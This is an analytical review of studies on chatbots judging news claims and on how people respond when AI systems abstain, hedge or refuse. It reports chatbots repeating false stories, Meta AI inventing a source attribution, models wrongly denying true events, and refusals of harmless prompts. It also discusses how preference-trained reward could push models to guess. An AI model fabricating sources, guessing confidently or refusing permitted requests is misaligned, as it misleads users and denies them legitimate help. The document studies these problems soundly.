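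When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They therefore caught 94% of the fabricated passages and wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the genuine ones. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would flag both equally often, so Zhang and Stadie slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the models can't tell fabricated articles from genuine ones.

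The models can therefore often identify the most suspicious of several passages, but not how suspicious a passage has to look before it is probably fake. With the hint, they don't need such a threshold, because they are given the number of fakes. Without it, they do, and because some genuine news looks odder than some fabrications, a threshold that flags less real news also misses more fakes. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, flagged far fewer genuine passages than the other models but was the only one to miss any fakes. A better model could separate the two more accurately, but a well-written fake and a surprising true report may differ only in whether the event happened, which can't be determined from the text alone.

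### Chatbots that can search

Chatbots used to decline more questions about the news. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, regularly tests leading chatbots on such claims. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, by which time they were searching the web. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's verdict that "eschewing caution has had a real cost".

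The share of replies that neither abstained nor made a false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, which is a benefit if all of those replies were sound. In that case, under Kalai and colleagues' partial-credit rule, in which an abstention scores *t*, the chatbots of 2025 do better than those of 2024 if *t* is below about 0.45. Anyone who considers a false claim about the news much worse than no answer would judge the 2025 chatbots to be worse.

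More recent results are better. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked a neutral question about each story, such as whether something had happened, and a leading one, such as why it had happened (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%). Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026).

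One of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise. The question has the same form as Wired's question about Maduro, but here the chatbots were right to deny it.

All 15 stories were false, so the test measures how often chatbots accept false stories but not how often they reject true ones. A chatbot that replied "That didn't happen" to everything would have had no complete failures. To find out whether chatbots have become better at judging news or just more suspicious, the test would need to include surprising stories that were true.

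One reply in the NPR test included a reasonable "could not verify", but too late. The question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and described what had supposedly been reported. The reply didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation "yet", a word that suggests confirmation was coming. NPR didn't count this as a debunking.

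ChatGPT did better with a question about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It thus identified the problem with the evidence without claiming to know the true number. NPR asked its questions only in English. In a separate test, NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin about a petition to impeach the president, and DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

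Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims that it was about to debunk. In August 2026 it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before its articles came out and six afterwards. It didn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that some of the models were out of date, and OpenAI that Full Fact had used a channel for developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT.

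In most of the errors, a model accepted something false, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. This is to be expected, since most of the claims tested were false. But in at least four errors, a model denied something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, both before and after Full Fact published its article. Grok at first answered correctly that the British prime minister had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. When asked again after the fact-check appeared, it claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

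A fake picture can also accompany a real event. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that AI tools had produced some of the widely shared pictures of Maduro under guard. A chatbot shown one of them should have replied that the picture was fake but the capture was real. Treating the fake picture as evidence against the capture would have repeated ChatGPT's mistake.

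Questions that mix true and false details are harder for chatbots than questions with only true or only false details. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in questions about real news, as a user who misremembered them might. Models that answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly got 19% to 70% of the altered ones right, and the worst model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. One model noticed 80% of the false details, the most of any, but gave fewer right answers than a model that noticed 59% and was better at finding the right story.

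Even a good search depends on what others have already published. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false stories that had little reliable coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that the models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the rest. In the first hours after an event, a false story usually has no fact-check, and a true one may have only a few reports to confirm it.

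## How people judge a system that declines or hedges

In the first hours after an event, "I can't verify that" may be the best reply a chatbot can give, though users may dislike it. Developers have reason to care whether users like a reply, because they compete for users and train models partly on what people say they prefer. But satisfaction must be distinguished from *reliance*, the extent to which people act on what a system tells them, because people can like a reply that misleads them and act sensibly on one that annoys them.

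### Correct answers, false answers and no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate 18 replies each. The replies were to 36 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers general subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a false one to each question, and checked both against a reference answer. The third possible reply was "I'm unable to answer that question."

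Participants saw one reply to each question, typed out on the screen as if a model were writing it live. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and, if the reply was an answer, how accurate they thought it was. Five groups of about 120 people saw different numbers of abstentions. For two of the groups, each abstention came with a reason.

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions | Satisfaction with abstentions |
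|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 9 | 9 | 0 | |
| Few, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw abstentions, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with abstentions. Average satisfaction, inferred from the published figures, was about 3.75 for correct answers and 3.00 for false ones, both far above any figure for abstentions.

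Participants also rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues infer that people value a definite answer for its own sake, since participants preferred the false answers to abstentions even though they noticed the lower accuracy. But the accuracy ratings averaged 3.50, with a gap of about 0.8 between correct and false answers. That puts the false answers at about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant thought a false answer was fairly accurate. These averages therefore can't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. Testing that would require looking only at the false answers that a participant had recognised as false.

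Every question had a known answer, so each abstention was a false refusal, and participants who suspected this had good reason to rate it poorly. People might rate an abstention more favorably when nobody can know the answer, as with a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050.

Participants' dislike of individual replies didn't carry over to the system as a whole. At the end, they rated it on 13 items, such as how competent, trustworthy and useful it seemed, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups. With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point, but not one comparable to the gap between an answer and an abstention.

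The abstentions also did not lower satisfaction with the other replies. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21 in the group that got two explained abstentions and 3.38 in the group that always got an answer. The abstentions themselves averaged 1.91, and replacing two ratings of 3.38 with two of 1.91 lowers an 18-reply average by about 0.16, which is nearly all of the 0.17 difference.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people believe a chatbot's answers more if it sometimes admits that it can't answer. Participants judged the answers equally accurate, and the system equally confident in them, whether or not it ever declined. A developer might hope for such a benefit, because users could reasonably conclude from these admissions that the chatbot answers only when it has good grounds.

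Participants were right not to place extra trust in the answers of a chatbot that sometimes declined, because the researchers had assigned the abstentions regardless of whether a model would have answered correctly, and half of the answers were false in every group. A chatbot that declines mainly when it would have been wrong does deserve more trust when it answers, but users would need a way to find out that it does this. These participants didn't learn which answers were false until the study was over.

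### What an explanation adds

The explained abstentions continued with either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". When abstentions were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't statistically significant. The two reasons worked equally well.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones. However, the problem with frequent refusals may have been at least partly the repeated wording. Participants who saw two abstentions got each reason once, while those who saw four got each reason twice. A sentence that seems to be about the question the first time may look like a stock phrase the second time. Four reasons that each referred to the particular question might have worked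 better.

The researchers had assigned the reasons in advance, so none of them was true. Neither model had searched and found too little, or found sources that disagreed. Being given a reason raised satisfaction, whether or not the reason described anything real. A developer who looked only at ratings would therefore want a model to state a reason every time, even though Suresh and colleagues found that such reasons can be unreliable.

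People rated the two reasons equally, but one is more useful than the other. Someone who learns that two newspapers disagree about the senator can read both, while someone who learns that there was too little information can only wait or search elsewhere. The study asked people how satisfied they were but didn't let them act on the reason they were given, so it couldn't detect this advantage.

### People who want a definite answer

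Some people prefer definite knowledge to uncertainty more strongly than others do, a trait psychologists call the *need for cognitive closure*. Nahar and colleagues measured it by asking participants how well six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain", described them.

People with a high need for closure were not especially annoyed when a chatbot declined, although one would expect them to be. The satisfaction gap between answers and abstentions was 1.93 points for people well above the average need for closure and 1.96 for people well below it.

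Need for closure did matter in two other ways. People with a high need for closure rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes declined, while other people rated both kinds about the same. People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with a gap of 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure.

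These results complicate adapting a chatbot to each user, because the people who would most appreciate one that never declines are also a little less likely to notice when it is wrong. Nahar and colleagues advise against lowering the standard for answering to please these people, and suggest fuller explanations and clearer next steps instead. The evidence that explanations help them more than others is mixed. They ended the study with a better opinion of AI refusals if the refusals they saw had come with reasons, but a direct test did not find that giving reasons improved their satisfaction with the abstentions significantly more than it did for other people.

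All of these ratings are of prepared replies to questions that participants had not chosen. Participants had no use for the answers and couldn't rephrase a question or ask a follow-up. In ordinary use, people may later be harmed by relying on a false answer, and they can try again when the system declines to answer. Both possibilities would tend to narrow the gap that Nahar and colleagues measured. Most participants also used AI tools at least a few times a week, so the results may not hold for people with less experience.

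### Styles of declining

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four ways a chatbot can decline a request. It could decline briefly, give a factual reason, stress that the request was inappropriate, or divert the user to something it could help with. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting reply, which has the form "I can't provide specifics on that, but I can discuss this."

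The researchers ran two studies, one about requests that a model lacks the technical means to fulfil and one about requests that its developer's policies forbid, so the results don't rest on safety refusals alone. Lacking a technical ability differs from lacking evidence, but the preferred style also suits an abstention well. For example, a chatbot that can't confirm the senator's hospital stay can offer what her office has published that week.

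Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, dealt only with safety refusals. Their 480 participants rated eight replies each to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. Before each reply, the participant read a motive to adopt, which might be compiling a light-hearted book or finding jokes to turn against a group of people. The reply then followed one of five strategies:

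- **Direct refusal** declines and says nothing else.
- **Explained refusal** gives the reason for declining.
- **Redirection** declines and offers related information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information, leaves out anything specific enough to act on, and never mentions declining.
- **Full compliance** does what the user asked.

People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Direct refusal lowered their ratings the most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Explained refusal and redirection fell in between.

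The finding that a bare refusal is the worst option agrees with the other two studies and probably carries over to abstention. The success of partial compliance carries over less easily. In a safety refusal, the model is vague in order to withhold details it may well have. If a chatbot lacks the details, the same vagueness hides that from the user. Asked whether the senator went into hospital on Tuesday, it might reply with general remarks about her health and recent absences, and the user might be fairly satisfied without realising that it had found nothing about Tuesday. An honest reply would say clearly that the chatbot couldn't confirm the visit and add the general information. That would make it a redirection, which people rated lower than partial compliance.

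People react more strongly to safety refusals than to other refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the replies, including a "technical" category for those in which a model cites its own limits, such as a lack of information or of access to live data.

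| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Safety refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won twice as often as safety refusals. Pasch suggests that people accept a limitation as a fact about the system but take a safety refusal as a judgement on themselves. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that received safety refusals as unsafe. Many of those users had asked for something harmless and had good reason to be annoyed. Studies of safety refusals therefore probably overstate how much people mind an abstention.

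Length mattered only for safety refusals, where longer ones won more often. Technical refusals did better when they stayed close to the subject of the prompt. This partly supports the idea that a reason tied to the question does better than a stock refusal, although Pasch measured only how similar the reply was to the prompt, not whether it contained a reason.

### Hedged answers and reliance

Most replies with a technical disclaimer in Pasch's data are hedged answers, such as a guess at a football team's line-up with a warning that nobody can be sure. People liked these replies much better than refusals and somewhat less than ordinary answers. Such preferences don't show whether hedges make people rely on a system more sensibly, because that depends on what people do when the answer is wrong.

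Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedged answers, using 404 participants and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot but presented as coming from an invented AI search engine. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could follow the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

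| | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and answer more questions correctly, but people were also least willing to use this version again. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, which were not statistically significant.

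The hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. On the four questions the system got wrong, people without the AI were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its unhedged answers. When an answer in the first-person group carried a hedge, people avoided the system's mistake only about half the time. One cause is that people who see an answer are less likely to search for themselves. Of those without the AI, 93% based their answers on their own web searches, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised this share from 23% to 34%.

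"I'm not sure" may work better than "It's not clear" because people attribute the uncertainty to different causes. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person wording blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal wording. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or unreliable or conflicting sources. Participants thus partly distinguished a statement about the speaker from one about the evidence. Someone who thinks the evidence is unclear has less reason to expect a search to do better than the system did. These figures are only suggestive, because they come from open-ended comments that the researchers sorted by theme.

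Another limitation is that Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right. They could still improve users' accuracy because the system was wrong half the time. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 33% to 48% when the system was wrong, and lowered it from 95% to 83% when the system was right. At those rates, random hedging helps only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 8 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3 when it was right, which puts the limit at about 74%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would make its users less accurate by hedging at random, so it has to hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

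By default, a model's wording often doesn't match its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

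A system could also omit doubtful claims or make them vaguer without saying that they are doubtful. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 employees of their own company read AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the individual facts were wrong. One group saw the plain text. For the others, the researchers highlighted the doubtful parts, highlighted the reliable parts, replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", or made the doubtful parts vaguer. For example, they changed "Before moving to Paris in 1950" to "before moving to another country in the 1950s".

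| Treatment of doubtful content | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check Wikipedia. People whose text had gaps or vague passages trusted the system more than the other three groups did, and they judged statements better than those who saw the doubtful parts highlighted. They didn't rate the text as significantly less complete.

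Do and Geyer recommend hiding doubtful content on this basis, but their test was unusually favourable to hiding. Human annotators had already checked every fact, so the "doubtful" parts were precisely the false ones. Hiding them left a text with no known errors, which people trusted more because it was more accurate. A real system has only its own estimates, so it would hide some true facts and leave some false ones in place. Readers who came across the remaining errors might be worse off than before, since nothing would warn them. The test of judgement also favoured hiding, because readers of the plain text had just seen the false statements presented as fact. Readers of the text with those statements hidden had not, so they could do better without being any more critical.

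Making a passage vaguer is still the best counterpart here to Zheng and colleagues' partial compliance, and it avoids the main objection to partial compliance. "Another country in the 1950s" is less informative than "Paris in 1950", but it is true and answers the question as far as the evidence allows. This works only when the system has reliable information at a less specific level. If a chatbot has no reliable information about whether the senator was in hospital, it cannot make "yes" safe by making it less precise.

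### Would training on ratings teach models to guess?

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which many developers use, the scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one they will prefer. In the standard version, if the reward model gives scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ to two replies, the probability that a person prefers the first is

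1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess. They imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is "State College", which is false, and the other is that the model isn't confident enough to answer. The user may suspect that the first is wrong and prefer it anyway because it is concrete. The argument runs:

1. People prefer a false answer to an abstention.
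2. Training makes a model more likely to write what people prefer.
3. So a model trained this way will learn to guess when it doesn't know.

The size of the incentive can be worked out from their ratings, if one treats satisfaction as the reward. Let *R* be the average rating of a right answer, *W* that of a wrong one and *D* that of an abstention. A model with a probability *p* of being right does better on average by answering when

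*p* > (*D* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

The right-hand side is a threshold, like *t* in Kalai and colleagues' partial-credit rule. With 3.75 for *R*, 3.00 for *W* and 1.91 for an abstention with a reason, it is about −1.5. A negative threshold means that the model should answer even if it is certain to be wrong. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a threshold of zero, so it favors answering less strongly.

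Having raters check the facts would help, but it wouldn't be enough. If they caught every false answer and gave it the lowest possible mark, 1, while their other ratings stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 0.33 for an abstention with a reason and 0.08 for one without. The model would then abstain when it was very unsure, but it would still answer in many cases where it was more likely wrong than right. Raters also need instructions to credit an abstention for avoiding a wrong answer. A developer could give them the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks not answering above answering wrongly.

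These calculations assume the first premise, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated replies one at a time and never saw a false answer and an abstention to the same question side by side, as raters do when they compare replies. Their ratings therefore can't show whether seeing both would make a rater suspicious of the confident answer or make the abstention look even less helpful.

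Pasch's data do come from side-by-side comparisons, which developers can use for training. Excluding ties, technical refusals won about 26% of the time. A reward model that reproduced this win rate would score a technical refusal roughly one unit below its typical opponent in the formula above. But Pasch didn't check which answers were correct. If the other model answered correctly, the user was right to prefer it, and a reward model trained on that preference would discourage false refusals. The data show that models lose votes when they decline, but not how often they lose to a false answer.

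The second premise also needs care, because a reward model's scores can differ from users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues used five common reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, to score their five ways of answering a risky request. Partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring form of refusal, although users liked it best. Several of the models gave their top score to direct refusal, which users liked least, when the user's motive was harmful. Two others scored full compliance highest for requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive. So a reward model may score declining higher than users would, and training with two different reward models may change a chatbot's behaviour in opposite ways. These results cover only safety refusals, which developers have an obvious reason to reward, so they don't show how the same reward models would score "I don't know" against a confident mistake.

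Human preferences also don't have to be the only source of reward, since developers can train with fixed scores, as Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did. The models that Wilcox and colleagues tested ranged from declining most questions to declining almost none, so human ratings, whatever part they played in training, didn't make every model guess.

A last reply to the argument is that developers could ask people to rate whole conversations. In Nahar and colleagues' study, ratings on the 13-item evaluation at the end were about the same whether or not the system had declined, so training on such ratings would punish abstention much less. But it would also give the model a weaker signal about which of its replies were good. And it wouldn't reward the model for declining at the right moments, because participants who can't tell a well-placed abstention from a needless one will rate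 both the same.

Nahar and colleagues recommend separately measuring whether a system's answers are correct, whether it declines when it should, and how people rate it. A developer who did so could also test a reward model on the missing comparison, by having it score a false answer and an abstention to the same question. If the false answer scores higher, the developer can correct the reward before training a chatbot on it.

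## What people conclude about a claim that the AI could not verify

People may dislike "I can't verify that" and still draw a conclusion from it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a senator went into hospital already has some idea of how likely that is. The reply is only about the chatbot's evidence, but there is one reason to expect it to raise the person's estimate and another to expect it to lower it.

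When a chatbot says it cannot verify a claim, readers may take this as a polite way of saying the claim is false, because they assume the chatbot would have found the story if it were true. They may instead think the claim survived a check, assuming that the chatbot would have debunked it if it were false.

Either inference can be sound, depending on the chatbot. Let *a* be the probability that it replies "I can't verify that" to a true claim, and *b* the probability that it gives this reply to a false one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who hears the reply should update like this:

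odds that the claim is true afterwards = odds beforehand × *a*/*b*.

Suppose a chatbot with a good search tool confirms 90% of true claims, refutes half of the false ones, and says it could not verify the rest. It gives that reply to 10% of true claims and 50% of false ones, so a claim that seemed as likely true as false drops to a probability of 17%. If another chatbot recognises most hoaxes but knows nothing about recent events, it gives the reply more often to true claims than to false ones, and the reply should raise belief. The reply should change nothing only if the two rates are equal. Chatbots don't report either rate, so readers have to guess.

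### An experiment with an early ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how ChatGPT's fact checks affect belief in political headlines. They recruited 2,159 people in the United States and showed each of them the same 40 headlines, half true and half false. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half Republicans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Each group had four conditions:

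- the headlines alone;
- the headlines with ChatGPT's reply below each one;
- the headlines with the option to reveal ChatGPT's reply;
- the headlines with fact checks written by people.

The researchers asked ChatGPT once about each headline, using the question "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" Three of the researchers then sorted the replies.

| | ChatGPT called it true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT called it false |
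|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT thus identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. This version, based on GPT-3.5, had no web search, and by its own account its knowledge ended in 2021. Some of the true headlines were from August and September 2022. In one, a company called Digital World Acquisition Corp urged shareholders to delay a merger with Trump Media. ChatGPT replied that it wasn't aware of any such company and called the story highly unlikely, much as a later version denied the capture of Maduro.

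In their preregistered main analysis, DeVerna and colleagues measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. ChatGPT's replies lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The human fact checks raised it by 18.1 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

The comparison with human fact-checks mainly shows that clear and accurate checks help, not that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written the human checks. Those checks opened with a clear verdict, which was right for all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT was right about only 21. The researchers added the human checks at reviewers' request and tested them a year after the rest.

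The results for "unsure" replies come from an exploratory analysis. Among people who saw every reply, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines that received "unsure" replies rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 16.4), and willingness to share them rose by 9.8 points. Belief in the 13 true headlines that received "unsure" replies hardly changed.

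The rise supports the idea that readers think an unverified claim has been checked and not disproved, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two headlines. One was that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members. ChatGPT replied, "I am unable to verify the credibility of this claim", and added that if it was true, the group would probably face strong condemnation. The other was that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican". ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want this, but that it was hard to tell without more context.

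Only the reply about Blacks 4 Trump contains the words "unable to verify". The reply about Taco Bell gives a reason to find the claim plausible, and that may have raised belief more than the uncertainty did. The confidence interval reflects differences between participants, so it can't show whether another pair of headlines would have had the same effect. Merely seeing a reply may also have raised belief. In a supplementary analysis, belief rose by about 3 points even for the false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false.

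DeVerna and colleagues treat the rise in belief as harmful, and it was for these two headlines, which were false. But ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and only 10% of the false ones, so *a*/*b* was 6.5. Someone who knew these rates should have concluded that a headline ChatGPT was unsure about had an 87% chance of being true. Participants didn't know the rates and don't seem to have worked them out, since they believed the 13 true headlines ChatGPT was unsure about no more than people who saw no replies did.

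When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's reply, they looked at it for slightly more than half of the headlines, and average discernment didn't change. People who looked were 28 points more likely than people who didn't to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about. The gap was similar, at 29 points, for the false headlines that ChatGPT called false. Being told that a headline is false is unlikely to make people believe it, so they probably asked about headlines they were already inclined to believe, then kept their opinion. DeVerna and colleagues also warn that these differences aren't causal, because participants chose what to look at.

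DeVerna and colleagues published the experiment in December 2024, nearly two years after they collected the model's replies. In an interview with Dolan for *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (2025), DeVerna called that version of the model "now outdated" and pointed out that participants saw only one response to each headline.

Removing "unsure" as an answer would not have fixed the problem. When the researchers asked a 2024 version of ChatGPT to reply only "True" or "False", it called 13 of the 20 true headlines false. That kind of error had done measurable damage in the experiment, unlike an "unsure" answer about a true headline.

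### A newer chatbot that searches the web

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports the closest test with a recent model. Its chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search and began each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The paper is mainly about political bias, so one chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. In study 1 everyone used both chatbots, and in study 2 people chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

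| Verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |

In three of the four columns, "Unverifiable" lowered trust 63% to 78% as much as "False" did. This fits the idea that people take "Unverifiable" as a polite way of saying "False". For true headlines in study 2, however, trust rose slightly. Not all of the changes were statistically significant. "Unverifiable" verdicts were fairly rare, since the chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

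The study doesn't show that the word "Unverifiable" alone lowered trust. The chatbots explained each verdict in up to 300 words, so a reply might have included reasons for doubt. The researchers didn't assign verdicts at random, so the headlines that a chatbot couldn't verify may have differed from the rest. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot.

DeVerna and colleagues found no overall benefit from ChatGPT's fact-checks, while He and colleagues found that correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction. He and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: their chatbot could search and was set up for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people could ask it questions instead of reading a screenshot. These differences might also explain why a verdict of "Unverifiable" mostly lowered trust while ChatGPT's uncertainty raised belief.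 When a chatbot searches and finds nothing, that is some evidence against the claim, but the older ChatGPT couldn't search and answered only from its training data. No one has tested which of these differences matters.

In another recent study, researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks and found them 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while a chatbot was assisting them, according to Conner-Simons in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. This result covers chatbot assistance in general and doesn't separate out the replies in which the chatbot couldn't decide.

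### Labels written by people

Experiments with human fact-checkers' labels can better isolate the effect of wording. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021), 11,145 American adults aged 18 to 36 saw rumours from a list of ten that the fact-checking site Snopes classed as unproven. They rated a rumour from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), saw a randomly chosen label or none, and rated it again. The labels included charts of how invented fact-checkers had voted.

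Readers rated rumours labelled "Lack of Evidence" 0.21 points lower on average than rumours with no label, and close to those labelled "Mostly False". This is strong evidence that readers can take missing evidence as a softer way of saying "false", though the change is small on a scale that spans four points. "Mixed Evidence", for votes spread over the whole range, and "Divided Evidence", for sharply opposed votes, made no significant difference, so readers didn't rate a rumour lower merely because fact-checkers were undecided.

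Park and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to a general aversion to uncertainty. Participants may instead have assumed that fact-checkers would have found evidence if the rumour were true. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't vary how hard the fact-checkers had looked.

A University of Kansas study tested labels closer to "cannot verify". The researchers showed about 750 people a false article claiming that a lack of vitamin B17 could cause cancer, and varied its author, writing style and label ("suspicious" or "unverified"), according to the University of Kansas' *Study examines what makes people susceptible to fake health news* (2021). *When Facebook, Twitter flag posts as 'unverified,' readers listen* (2021) reports that either label made people much less likely to believe the article, follow its advice or share it, but gives no figures. The author's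 credentials and the writing style made no significant difference.

This also supports the idea that people take "unverified" as a polite way of saying "false". However, the findings were preliminary conference results, and the published summaries combine "unverified" with "suspicious", which is closer to an accusation. The study also used only one article, which was false, so it can't show whether "unverified" would have done equal damage to a true one.

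"Disputed" has a different meaning again, because it reports that people disagree but not who has the better evidence. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (Blanchar and Norris, 2024) describes a December 2020 experiment in which 1,078 Americans saw four tweets by Donald Trump that falsely alleged election fraud. Half of the participants saw the tweets with Twitter's tag, "This claim about election fraud is disputed". All participants rated the claims from 1 (extremely false) to 7 (extremely true).

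| Voters | Change in rated truth with the tag | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters overall | +0.16 | Not significant |
| Trump voters with high political knowledge | +0.58 | Borderline |
| Trump voters who had doubted there was fraud | +0.59 | Significant |
| Third-party voters and non-voters | −0.62 | Borderline |

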